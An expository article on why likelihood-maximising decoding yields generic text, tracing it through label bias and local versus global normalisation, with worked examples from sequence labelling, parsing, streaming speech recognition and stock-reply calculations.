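# Why likelihood-maximising decoding favours generic text: label bias and local normalisation in language models

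## How a language model scores text and how a decoder searches it

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A separate procedure, the decoder, uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again on the longer passage. The most obvious decoder searches for the most probable text. This became the usual practice in machine translation, but in stories, articles and conversation it tends to produce generic text, which would fit many contexts and contains little that is specific to its own. One argument traces this to local normalisation, the rule that the probabilities of the possible next tokens must sum to one at every step. The argument borrows from older work on labelling sequences, where researchers named a related fault label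 bias.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a news story about young whales stranding on the coast of Western Australia. GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continued the story from its first sentence. Beam search, a decoder that looks for high-probability continuations, produced the statement that the number of stranded whales had "increased by more than 50 per cent in the past year", then kept repeating it with small changes of wording. The human writer's next sentence attributed the strandings to poor nutrition, and the one after that named Carly Holyoake, a researcher at Murdoch University, and the conference in Perth where Holyoake spoke.

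Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 assigned far more probability per token to its own beam-search output than to human text, even though training adjusts a model's parameters to make human-written passages as probable as possible. The beam-search output had a perplexity of 1.48, compared with 12.38 for the human text. Perplexity is explained below, and a lower value means the text is more predictable to the model.

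### From raw scores to the probability of a text

The model works with a fixed vocabulary, which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. For a given prefix, meaning the text so far, the network outputs one number per token, its logit. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

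$$p(v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp z(v \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{u} \exp z(u \mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the prefix before position $t$, $z$ is the logit, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a toy model has only four possible continuations of "She opened the". Their exponentiated logits add up to 16, so each continuation's probability is its exponentiated logit divided by 16. The last column gives a measure defined later.

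| Next token | Logit | Exponentiated | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 2.08 | 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| letter | 1.39 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 |
| window | 0.69 | 2 | 0.125 | 3 |
| box | 0.69 | 2 | 0.125 | 3 |

The chain rule of probability extends this from one token to a whole text. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

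$$p(x) = \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Suppose that after "door" the toy model gives "and" 0.3, "with" 0.25, "to" 0.25 and "slowly" 0.2, and that after "letter" it gives "from" 0.8 and "and" 0.2. Then "door and" has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and "letter from" has 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. Real models also have a special token that marks the end of the text. It gets a share of the probability at every step, and choosing it multiplies the text's probability by that share, as with any other token.

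Local normalisation is one way to build a distribution over texts, but the chain rule holds however the distribution is built. Global normalisation instead lets the model give each whole text any non-negative score, then divides that score once by the sum of the scores of all texts. In both cases the divisor is called a partition function.

| | Local normalisation | Global normalisation |
|---|---|---|
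| Probability of a text | $\prod_t \dfrac{\exp z(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{Z(x_{<t})}$ | $\dfrac{\exp \sum_t z(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{Z}$ |
| Partition function | $Z(x_{<t}) = \sum_{v} \exp z(v \mid x_{<t})$ | $Z = \sum_{x'} \exp \sum_t z(x'_t \mid x'_{<t})$ |
| The sum runs over | every token in the vocabulary, afresh for each prefix | every complete text, once |

The same logits can give different distributions under the two schemes. Adding 5 to all four logits in the toy example changes nothing under local normalisation, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Aboulalaâ therefore describes logits as defined only up to a shift. Under global normalisation, the same addition multiplies the score of every text that begins "She opened the" by about 148, so those texts become more probable and all others less probable.

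Local normalisation is appealing largely because it takes less computation. Its partition function sums over the tokens in the vocabulary, while the global one sums over every possible text, and the global model is well defined only if that sum is finite. A globally normalised model also has next-token probabilities, by the chain rule, but computing one exactly requires summing the scores of all possible completions.

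### Surprisal, entropy, min-entropy and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is its negative log-probability. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. If "door" has probability 1/2 and "window" has probability 1/8, their surprisals are 1 bit and 3 bits. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. Training minimises the average surprisal over a large body of human writing.

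Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In the toy example it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Min-entropy is the surprisal of the most probable outcome, here 1 bit for "door". The two can differ widely. If "door" kept its probability of 0.5 and the other half were spread evenly over 1,024 tokens, the min-entropy would still be 1 bit, but the entropy would rise to 6 bits.

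Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. For the four-token distribution it is 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4, so the next token is about as uncertain as an even choice among 3.4 options. The perplexity of a particular text uses the average surprisal of the tokens it contains. "Letter from" has a total surprisal of 2.32 bits over two tokens, which gives a perplexity of 2.24, while "door and" has a perplexity of 2.58.

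### Searching for the most probable text

The most probable complete text is the mode of the distribution. Greedy search, the crudest way to look for it, appends the most probable next token at each step until the end token appears or the output reaches a set length. In the toy model, if texts stop after two tokens, greedy search picks "door" and then "and", for a probability of 0.15. It never evaluates "letter from", which has a probability of 0.20.

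Beam search keeps several candidates alive. With a beam width of $k$, it proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the prompt and keep the $k$ most probable first tokens.
2. Extend each surviving prefix by every token in the vocabulary and add the new token's log-probability to the running score.
3. Pool all the extensions, keep the $k$ with the highest scores and drop the rest.
4. Repeat until the surviving candidates have ended or reached the length limit, then return the best one.

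At width 2 the toy search keeps "door" and "letter", extends both, and finds "letter from". At width 1 it is greedy search. Each additional token can only lower the summed log-probability, which puts longer texts at a disadvantage, so many implementations use length normalisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common form, which divides the sum by the text's length raised to a power between 0.6 and 1. A power of 1 ranks texts by their average log-probability per token.

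Neither method is guaranteed to find the mode, but exact search is. One version uses the fact that no factor in the chain rule exceeds one, so a prefix never gains probability as it grows. The search follows one path to its end, records the score, then backs up and tries the alternatives, discarding any prefix that already scores below the best complete text so far. Once it has found "letter from" at 0.20, it can drop "window" and "box", both at 0.125, without examining any continuation of either. On real models this pruning may still leave too many texts to examine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of length twenty. Holtzman and colleagues treat the general problem as intractable, although they note that researchers have run exact search on translation models.

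### Drawing a text at random

Other decoders do not look for the most probable text. Ancestral sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so "door" follows "She opened the" half the time, and each whole text comes up with exactly the probability the model assigns it. However, sampling sometimes draws from the long tail of unlikely tokens. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model will condition everything after it on that mistake.

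Temperature sampling divides the logits by a number $T$ before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "door" from 0.5 to 0.73. As $T$ approaches zero, the method becomes greedy search, and a $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution.

Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from those. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, instead keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. At $p$ = 0.7, it keeps two tokens after "She opened the", three after "door" and one after "letter".

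### Two kinds of error and two kinds of task

A search for the most probable text can return bad text because of a search error or a model error. In a search error, the decoder misses a higher-scoring text, as greedy search missed "letter from". In a model error, the bad text has the highest score, so even a perfect search would return it. The name "model error" is slightly misleading because it covers any mismatch between score and quality, even when the model's probabilities match exactly how often people write each text.

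Holtzman and colleagues argued that search error could not explain the whale story and similar outputs, because human text has a much lower probability per token than the text beam search had already found. Beam search may still have missed some good text, other than the human text, that was more probable than its own output. Only exact search can determine whether it did for a given model and prompt.

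How much this matters depends on the task. In directed generation, the input nearly determines the output. Translation is the standard example, and Holtzman and colleagues also include summarisation and turning data into prose. In open-ended generation, such as writing a story or continuing an article, many different outputs are acceptable. Holtzman and colleagues place goal-oriented dialogue somewhere between the two.

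### What current systems use

The split between tasks largely persists today. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), recommends beam search when output length is fairly predictable, as in translation and summarisation, but describes it as a poor fit for dialogue and stories. It also reports that greedy search is still widely used. Aboulalaâ writes that conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search, and names nucleus sampling as the default at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Aboulalaâ cites no source for the claim about defaults, and the companies' developer pages describe the settings customers can change more than the decoding rule their servers apply.

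Those settings have been disappearing. Anthropic's API reference describes temperature as the amount of randomness in a response and gives its default as 1.0. But Anthropic's software documentation rules out top-k and custom top-p values for models released after Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting temperature can also make a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 fail. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p whenever the model is reasoning (working through a problem before it answers). The forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows an earlier case, in which a developer got an error message allowing only the default temperature of 1. Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards.

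A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A system with that default therefore samples from the model's own distribution, perhaps with the tail cut off, instead of searching for the most probable text. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the default of 1.0 because lower values, which push the output towards the most probable tokens, may cause looping and weaker performance on mathematics and reasoning. The guide gives no measurements of these effects.

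## Label bias in sequence labelling

Sequence labelling assigns a label to each item of a fixed input sequence, for example a part of speech to each word of a sentence. Bottou (1991) identified a fault in locally normalised models for such tasks in *Une Approche théorique de l'Apprentissage Connexionniste*, a doctoral thesis on speech recognition. Bottou later called it "a curious modeling problem" in *Structured Learning Systems*. Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira (2001) named it label bias in *Conditional Random Fields* and proposed a globally normalised model to remedy it.

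### Conservation of score mass

Lafferty and colleagues were thinking mainly of the maximum entropy Markov model (MEMM), which dates from 2000. An MEMM has a set of states, normally one per label, and moves from state to state as it reads the input. At each step it uses the current state and the input to compute a probability for every possible next state. These probabilities sum to one, so the transitions out of a state compete only with each other.

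Suppose that an amount of probability $m$ has reached state $s$. Whatever the input $x$, the amounts that go on to the next states $s'$ add up to $m$ again:

$$\sum_{s'} m \, p(s' \mid s, x) = m$$

The input can change how a state divides its probability among its outgoing transitions, but it cannot change the total. Bottou called this "conservation of score mass". A state with only one outgoing transition must give it all of that probability, whatever the input.

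Lafferty and colleagues illustrated the consequence with a small automaton, adapted from Bottou's thesis, for distinguishing the words "rib" and "rob". Two transitions leave the start state, both matching the letter r. One leads to state 1, whose only exit is meant for the letter i, and the other leads to state 4, whose only exit is meant for the letter o. Each path then has one more transition, for the final b.

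Suppose "rob" makes up 55% of the training examples, and the input is r, i, b. After reading r, the model gives state 1 a probability of 0.45 and state 4 a probability of 0.55. The next letter is i, which hardly ever followed state 4 in training. But the probabilities of a state's exits must sum to one, and state 4 has only one exit, so that exit gets probability 1. State 1 also has only one exit, which gets probability 1 too. The "rib" path ends with 0.45 × 1 × 1 = 0.45 and the "rob" path with 0.55 × 1 × 1 = 0.55, so the model outputs "rob", as it would for any middle letter.

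This is a model error, because "rob" is the most probable path under this model. A milder form occurs when a state has several exits but one almost always takes most of the probability. The input then has little influence, and a path through such states loses little probability, whereas a state with many plausible exits splits its probability among them.

Bottou had discussed two repairs. One was to merge states 1 and 4, so that the paths separate only after the middle letter is read. This is not always possible, and in larger models it can greatly increase the number of states. The other was to connect every state to every other and let training find a good structure, but this discards what the designer already knew about the task.

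Lafferty and colleagues instead dropped the requirement that probability be conserved. Their conditional random field (CRF) normalises globally, over all label sequences for the given input, so a transition can have a score of any size. Suppose the exit from state 1 scores 9 when the letter is i, and the exit from state 4 scores 1. The "rib" path then scores 0.45 × 9 = 4.05 and the "rob" path scores 0.55 × 1 = 0.55. This gives "rib" a probability of 0.88, because the middle letter outweighs the earlier preference for "rob".

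*Document Analysis with Transducers* (Bottou, Bengio and Le Cun, 1996) describes a system for reading the amounts on bank cheques. The system tries many ways of cutting the handwriting into characters, and some of the resulting images are not characters at all. A stray vertical bar, for example, may look only slightly like a "1" but even less like any other character. If the system normalises the scores for each image separately, the bar gets a high probability of being a "1", and the system loses the low raw score that should have ruled out the cut. Bottou and colleagues therefore kept the raw scores and normalised only at the end, over all the paths.

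### How much it cost on artificial and real data

Lafferty and colleagues generated data from a noisy version of the "rib" and "rob" automaton. Each state produced its own letter with probability 29/32 and each other letter with probability 1/32. They trained an MEMM and a CRF with the same states on 2,000 samples and tested them on 500. In a typical run the MEMM's error rate was 42%, which meant it failed to distinguish the two branches, while the CRF's was 4.6%. No model could have reached zero, since the noise sometimes swapped one word's middle letter for the other's.

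They built that test to expose label bias. In a less contrived test, they generated random sequences in which each label depended partly on the two labels before it, while the models could use only one. The CRF still generally beat the MEMM, often by 10 to 20% in relative terms.

The differences were smaller on real text. The task was to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using a corpus of 1.1 million words, half of which was used for training. The comparison included a hidden Markov model (HMM), an older design that assigns probabilities to the words as well as the tags.

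| Model | Error, all words | Error, words absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| MEMM | 6.37% | 54.61% |
| HMM | 5.69% | 45.99% |
| CRF | 5.55% | 48.05% |
| MEMM with spelling features | 4.81% | 26.99% |
| CRF with spelling features | 4.27% | 23.76% |

The spelling features recorded things like capital letters, hyphens and endings such as "-ing". Adding them lowered the MEMM's error by 1.56 points, about twice the reduction from switching to the CRF, so on this task better information about each word helped more than global normalisation.

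An HMM is locally normalised too. Its transition probabilities sum to one at every state, and so do its probabilities for the word each state produces. But its path scores also include the probability of the input, which explains its result. In the "rib" and "rob" example, state 4 produces i with probability only 1/32, so reading an i cuts the score of the "rob" path to 0.55 × 1/32, or about 0.017. The "rib" path keeps 0.45 × 29/32, or about 0.41. An unexpected letter therefore lowers a path's score after the branch point, which cannot happen in the MEMM.

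### What a local model cannot represent

Better training cannot cure label bias in one class of models, as Andor, Alberti and colleagues proved in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (2016). Smith and Johnson gave the original proof, for a narrower class, in *Weighted and Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars Are Equally Expressive* (2007). Both papers credit Michael Collins with the idea for the example behind the proof.

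The theorem compares two models that label an input $x_1 \dots x_n$ from left to right. When either of them scores label $d_i$, it can use all the earlier labels but only the first $i$ items of the input. One normalises locally and the other globally. Let $\mathcal{P}_L$ be the set of all conditional distributions $p(d_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n})$ that the local model can produce, with any scoring function at all, and $\mathcal{P}_G$ the corresponding set for the global model. Then

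$$\mathcal{P}_L \subsetneq \mathcal{P}_G$$

Half of the proof is easy. If the global model uses the local model's log-probabilities as its scores, its partition function is one and the two distributions match. For the other half, Andor and colleagues needed a distribution that only the global model can produce. They took a language with just two sentences:

| Input | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| a b c | A B C |
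| a b e | A D E |

The label of b depends on the next item. At the second step, however, the local model has received only "a b", which is the same in both sentences. No factor in a product of probabilities exceeds one, so

$$p_L(\mathrm{A\,B\,C} \mid \mathrm{a\,b\,c}) \le p_L(\mathrm{B} \mid \mathrm{A}, \mathrm{a\,b})$$

$$p_L(\mathrm{A\,D\,E} \mid \mathrm{a\,b\,e}) \le p_L(\mathrm{D} \mid \mathrm{A}, \mathrm{a\,b})$$

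B and D are alternatives at the same step, so the two right-hand sides add up to at most one. The local model can give one sentence's correct answer a probability of 1 and the other's 0, or it can give each 0.5. A larger network or more training data would not change that limit.

The global model needs only one parameter, $\alpha$. It adds $\alpha$ to a sequence's score for every pair of neighbouring labels and every item-label pair that occurs in the table. For "a b c", the labels A B C score $5\alpha$ and every other sequence scores at most $4\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, the probability of A B C approaches one, as does that of A D E for "a b e". This model also scores the second label without access to the third item. But when the third item is c, the third label can add $2\alpha$ after B and only $\alpha$ after D, and this difference remains because the model does not normalise scores at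 that step.

One item of lookahead solves this example, because the local model then has c or e available at the second step and can choose B or D with certainty. But no fixed amount of lookahead is enough in general, because repeating b enough times puts the deciding item out of range.

Access to the whole input does remove the gap. By the chain rule, any distribution over label sequences satisfies

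$$p(d_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_i p(d_i \mid d_{1:i-1}, x_{1:n})$$

A local model can match a global one exactly if every factor can depend on all of $x$. The restricted model fails because each factor depends on $x_{1:i}$ instead of $x_{1:n}$. Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, describes this as assuming that the labels already chosen are independent of later input, given the input so far.

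A local model may not learn a distribution even if it can represent it. Andor and colleagues note that using more of the input requires more powerful learning methods and perhaps more data. They cite experiments from 2008 in which local classifiers with richer features still performed worse than CRFs at parsing and at finding names in text.

### Models that also generate the input

Andor and colleagues limit the theorem in a footnote to conditional models, which take the input as given. The results are quite different for joint models, which assign a probability to the input and the labels together, and local normalisation may not reduce their expressive power.

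A context-free grammar is a set of rules that build a sentence and its parse tree by replacing symbols with other symbols or words. In a weighted grammar, each rule can have any positive weight, and a tree's score is the product of its rules' weights. In a probabilistic grammar, the weights of the rules for replacing each symbol must also sum to one. Earlier work showed that the two kinds can define the same probability distributions over trees, provided the weighted grammar's partition function is finite.

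The proof converts one kind into the other. Let $Z(X)$ be the total score of all the trees that can grow from symbol $X$. The new weight of a rule that replaces $X$ with $Y_1 \dots Y_k$ is

$$\theta' = \theta \, \frac{Z(Y_1) \cdots Z(Y_k)}{Z(X)}$$

Suppose $X$ can become either $Y$ or $W$, both with weight 1, and the trees below $Y$ have a total score of 3 while those below $W$ have a total of 1. The new weights are 3/4 for $Y$ and 1/4 for $W$. Each new weight already accounts for the total score of everything that could follow that choice. This is possible because the totals depend only on the grammar. In the "a b c" example, the totals depend on whether c or e comes next, and the local model has to choose before that symbol is available.

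Smith and Johnson extended the equivalence to the conditional distributions over trees given a sentence, which parsers use. Their result holds even for grammars with an infinite partition function, as long as the total weight for each sentence length is finite. Their method shrinks every rule's weight by a constant factor for each word the rule produces. The weights of all parses of a given sentence shrink equally, so their relative probabilities stay the same, and the overall total becomes finite.

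The same result applies to labelling. HMMs and CRFs with matching structure can represent the same conditional distributions, so Smith and Johnson attribute any difference in accuracy to training or to extra features. On that view, the CRF's lead of 0.14 points over the HMM in part-of-speech tagging came from training. An MEMM can represent only some of the conditional distributions that an HMM can when each word in the HMM depends on both the previous and the current state. If each word depends only on the current state, the HMM and the MEMM may each represent distributions that the other cannot. A language model also generates its text, so the theorem may not apply to it, although Ou argues that label bias does affect language models.

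### Parsing without lookahead

Andor and colleagues measured the effect on dependency parsing, which links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. They compared parsers restricted to the words read so far with parsers that could look ahead. The figures are the percentages of words linked correctly.

| Parser | Words so far only | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|
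| Local, beam search | 81.35 | 93.07 |
| Global, beam search | 93.60 | 94.01 |

Without lookahead, the local parser lost 11.7 points and the global parser lost 0.4. The global parser worked under the same restriction, so missing information cannot explain the local parser's loss. Both had read every word by the end of the sentence, but only the global parser could fully use the later words to overturn earlier choices. Beam search recovered little of the loss, since the local model scored 76.96 with greedy search.

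With lookahead, the local parser still scored almost one point below the global one, and Andor and colleagues suspect that label bias explains most of the gap. This is consistent with the theorem, because the parser's features described only the words around its current position, not the whole sentence. Training may also have contributed, since the local parser learned only from correct sequences of decisions, whereas the global one was then trained to score the correct sequence above the others in its beam.

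A third task, shortening news sentences by marking each word "keep" or "drop", produced a more extreme failure. For one sentence about Pervez Musharraf's appearance in court, the local model gave a probability of 0.13 to the version that greedy search found and 0.16 to dropping every word, so beam search returned an empty sentence. The global model gave the empty sentence a probability of less than 0.0001. Across the test set, widening the local model's beam from one to eight lowered its F1 score, which balances words wrongly kept against words wrongly dropped, from 78.72 to 75.69. The global model scored 81.41.

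Parsing strictly from left to right is still difficult for neural networks. *On the Challenges of Fully Incremental Neural Dependency Parsing* (Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2023) found that strictly left-to-right parsers lag considerably behind parsers with access to the whole sentence. That comparison does not separate the effect of label bias from the effect of having less information.

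### Streaming speech recognition

Most labelling systems can now read the whole input before they choose a label, which removes the condition the theorem needs. Live speech recognition is an exception because a streaming recogniser has to produce words while the person is still speaking. It is like the local model that has to label b before c or e arrives.

Variani, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Global Normalization for Streaming Speech Recognition in a Modular Framework*, argue that label bias is a main reason why streaming recognisers make more errors than non-streaming ones. A locally normalised model is trained to match the true probability of each label given the audio so far. Even if every estimate is exact, their product generally does not equal the probability of the transcript given the whole recording.

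To test this, Variani and colleagues built speech recognisers that differed only in normalisation and in access to later audio. They kept the global partition function computable by making each score depend on only a short history of output letters. The table gives the percentage of words wrong on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks with an easier ("clean") test set and a harder one.

| Recogniser | Clean speech | Harder speech |
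|---|---|---|
| Whole recording, local | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Whole recording, global | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Streaming, local | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| Streaming, global | 3.8 | 9.5 |

With the whole recording available, the choice between local and global normalisation made no difference, as expected from the theorem. In streaming mode, the global model closed about half of the gap on clean speech and about a third on the harder set. The rest presumably reflects the information that later audio would have added. Local models can also gain some lookahead by delaying their output until more audio arrives. When Variani and colleagues restricted this delay by allowing only one letter per slice of audio, errors rose by more than a third.

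Speech researchers still treat label bias as a problem. *Integration of Frame- and Label-synchronous Beam Search for Streaming Encoder-decoder Speech Recognition* (2023) lists it among the weaknesses of recognisers that predict each label from the previous ones, because such a model cannot easily recover once it has overrated a label. Global normalisation has not become the standard solution, however. In *Towards Maximum Likelihood Training for Transducer-based Streaming Speech Recognition*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) write that globally normalised recognisers are less accurate than mainstream locally normalised ones, with or without streaming. Their locally normalised streaming model had an error rate of 3.53% on the clean test set, compared with 3.8% for Variani and colleagues' globally normalised model, though the two systems differ in other ways.

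Lee and colleagues kept local normalisation and added a correction during training. Each time new audio arrives, they multiply the probability of the transcript so far by an estimate of

$$\gamma = \frac{p(\text{new audio} \mid \text{audio so far}, \text{transcript so far})}{p(\text{new audio} \mid \text{audio so far})}$$

If the transcript so far makes the new audio less likely, the ratio is below one and the transcript loses probability. An HMM lowers the probability of the "rob" path for the same reason when it reads an i. The correction reduced the error rate on clean speech from 3.53% to 3.27%, which closed about a quarter of the gap to a model with access to the whole recording. On the harder set, it closed about an eighth of the gap. But Lee and colleagues had to weaken the estimated ratio heavily by raising it to the power 0.05, and at a power of 0.25 the error rate on clean speech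 was higher than with no correction. The improvement therefore does not measure how much of the gap label bias causes.

The gap was still a research problem in 2026, when *Reducing the Offline-Streaming Gap for Unified ASR Transducer with Consistency Regularization* proposed an extra training objective that brings a recogniser's streaming behaviour closer to its behaviour with the whole recording.

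## Why the top-scoring text passes through predictable states

A chatbot answering a finished message has the whole input before it produces its first token, so it avoids the streaming recogniser's problem. Label bias could still affect it through the preference for states with few successors. Wang, Liu and Liu (2020) argued in *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* that this preference is a major reason why beam search produces generic text.

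### The cost of an open choice

Suppose $n$ tokens are equally plausible at one step of generation. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so each gets at most $1/n$, and whichever one the decoder picks adds at least $\log n$ to the text's surprisal. A text with few such steps therefore scores higher than a text with many, even if every token in both is sensible.

Wang and colleagues give the example of "Mr", which many words can follow. If 512 surnames were equally likely, each would have a surprisal of 9 bits. After "thank", "you" might have a probability of 0.9, which is a surprisal of only 0.15 bits. A text that names someone after "Mr" would have to be about 460 times as probable everywhere else to match the total probability of one that says "thank you". Wang and colleagues rank texts by average log-probability per token, so their version of the argument depends on how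 widely probability is spread over the possible next tokens, on average across the text.

The same thing can happen when a model writes code. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing*, studied a system that turns a request in English into a program by choosing one grammar rule after another. Rules that produce a variable name have much lower probabilities than other rules because there are many possible names. Huang and colleagues argue that the model will therefore tend to make early choices that don't require a variable name later.

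### The best completion of a prefix

The $1/n$ argument assumes equally plausible tokens and considers one step at a time. An exact version needs neither simplification. Split a text into a prefix $u$ and a completion $s$. By the chain rule,

$$\log p(us) = \log p(u) + \log p(s \mid u)$$

Once the prefix is fixed, only the last term can change, and the best completion is the one that makes it largest. The min-entropy of the suffix distribution is the surprisal of that completion:

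$$H_{\min}(S \mid u) = -\log \max_s p(s \mid u)$$

Substituting this into the chain rule gives

$$\max_s \log p(us) = \log p(u) - H_{\min}(S \mid u)$$

The term $\log p(u)$ depends on how often the prefix occurs, whatever follows it. The min-entropy term is the negative log-probability of the most probable completion, given the prefix. It is zero if the prefix has only one possible completion and $\log N$ if it has $N$ equally probable ones. A prefix therefore loses score for having many good continuations, because they all count towards $p(u)$ but the search can return only one of them.

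In the toy model from the start, "door" has a surprisal of 1 bit and its best completion adds 1.74 bits, for a total of 2.74. "Letter" has a surprisal of 2 bits, but its best completion adds only 0.32, for a total of 2.32. "Letter" therefore begins the most probable text, although "door" is twice as likely as a first token.

Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both state the preference in terms of entropy. The right quantity is min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely option. The two are equal when all options are equally probable, but otherwise min-entropy is smaller, and it can be much smaller. A prefix can therefore have many possible completions without being at a disadvantage, as long as one of them is clearly the most probable.

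The suffix distribution also covers everything up to the end of the text. "You" is nearly certain after "thank", but people give thanks for thousands of different things, so a long message that begins "thank you" may still have a low probability. Beam search has no direct access to the probability of the remaining text. It ranks unfinished texts by $p(u)$, or by a length-normalised version of it, and finds a predictable branch only if the prefix stays in the beam until its high-probability continuation starts to improve its rank.

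### One stock reply against a thousand specific ones

Suppose a model answers a message with the stock reply "I don't know" 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, it gives one of 1,000 specific replies, all equally good and equally likely.

| | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The stock reply | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| Each specific reply | 0.00095 | 10.04 |
| All specific replies together | 0.95 | 0.07 |

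The stock reply is about 53 times as probable as any specific reply, so an exact search always returns it, while sampling returns it one time in twenty. Of the 10.04 bits for a specific reply, 0.07 come from choosing a specific reply over the stock one, and 9.97, or $\log_2 1000$, come from choosing one particular reply out of a thousand.

Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, had made a similar calculation after a chat system they built at Google kept suggesting replies that were too short. They compared a correct long reply with a wrong reply of one token. The correct reply can be well ahead at the first token, but each later token has a probability below one and reduces that lead. If the specific replies in the example share a first token, they start with a lead of 19 to 1, or 4.25 bits. Picking one of the thousand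 specific replies subtracts 9.97 bits, which leaves that reply 5.72 bits behind, the same 53 to 1.

How rare does the stock reply have to be before it loses? Let its probability be $q$, with $N$ equally probable specific replies sharing the rest. The two kinds of reply tie when

$$q = \frac{1 - q}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1}{N + 1}$$

With 1,000 specific replies, the stock reply is the most probable whenever its probability is above 1 in 1,001. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) derived a more general condition for $M$ equally probable bad outputs, which they call low-entropy distractors. Each is more probable than any good output if their combined probability exceeds $1/(1 + N/M)$. The result therefore depends on the number of wordings as well as their total probability. If the model split its 5% evenly over 53 ways of saying "I don't know", each would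 be slightly less probable than a specific reply, and the search would return a specific reply.

The gap widens with length if a reply keeps presenting open choices. With $B$ equally good options at each of $L$ steps, there are $B^L$ specific replies, and the stock reply is ahead by a factor of

$$\frac{q}{1 - q} \, B^L$$

If $q = 0.05$ and each step has two equally likely options, the stock reply is less probable than each alternative after four choices and more probable after five. It is about 54 times as probable after ten choices and about 55,000 times as probable after twenty, while sampling still produces it one time in twenty. The stock reply would fail to become the most probable only if its probability fell exponentially as the alternatives grew longer.

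In real models, the number of plausible next tokens varies from step to step. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which can be read as the effective number of next tokens. The paper compares Llama base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to act as assistants. The further training could reduce the branching factor at the start of an output from about 12 to 1.2.

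If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 249,000 effective openings and the assistant about 2.5. To score highest, a stock reply would need a probability of only 1 in 249,000 in the base model, but nearly 29% in the assistant. These figures are rough because the branching factor usually falls as the text goes on, and because it is based on entropy instead of min-entropy, which can understate the best completion's probability.

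### From sampling to searching

There is a gradual path from sampling to searching, and following it shows where the preference for predictable branches comes from. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing each whole text with probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, which they call the power distribution. At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary sampling, and as $\alpha$ grows the mode takes all the probability. The total weight of the texts that begin with prefix $u$ is

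$$\sum_s p(us)^\alpha = p(u)^\alpha \sum_s p(s \mid u)^\alpha$$

The sum on the right is 1 for a prefix with a single completion and $N^{1-\alpha}$ for a prefix with $N$ equally probable ones. This sum has the same role as the min-entropy term in the earlier formula.

Low-temperature sampling, with $T = 1/\alpha$, also raises probabilities to the power $\alpha$, but it does so separately at each step and renormalises them before the next, which leaves out the sum over completions. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the two methods differ only by a factor that accounts for future completions.

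The difference is large in the stock-reply example. The table gives the chance of getting the stock reply when it starts with one token and all the specific replies start with another.

| $\alpha$ | Whole replies sharpened | Each step sharpened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.0008% |

A condition that Karan and Du derive implies that the stock reply becomes more likely than all the specific replies together once $\alpha$ passes about 1.74. Sharpening each step instead nearly eliminates the stock reply. *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) describes the limit as the temperature falls to zero. In that limit, normalising at each step gives greedy search, while normalising once over whole sequences gives the mode. In this example, the preference for predictable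 branches therefore comes from comparing whole texts, and renormalising at every step removes it.

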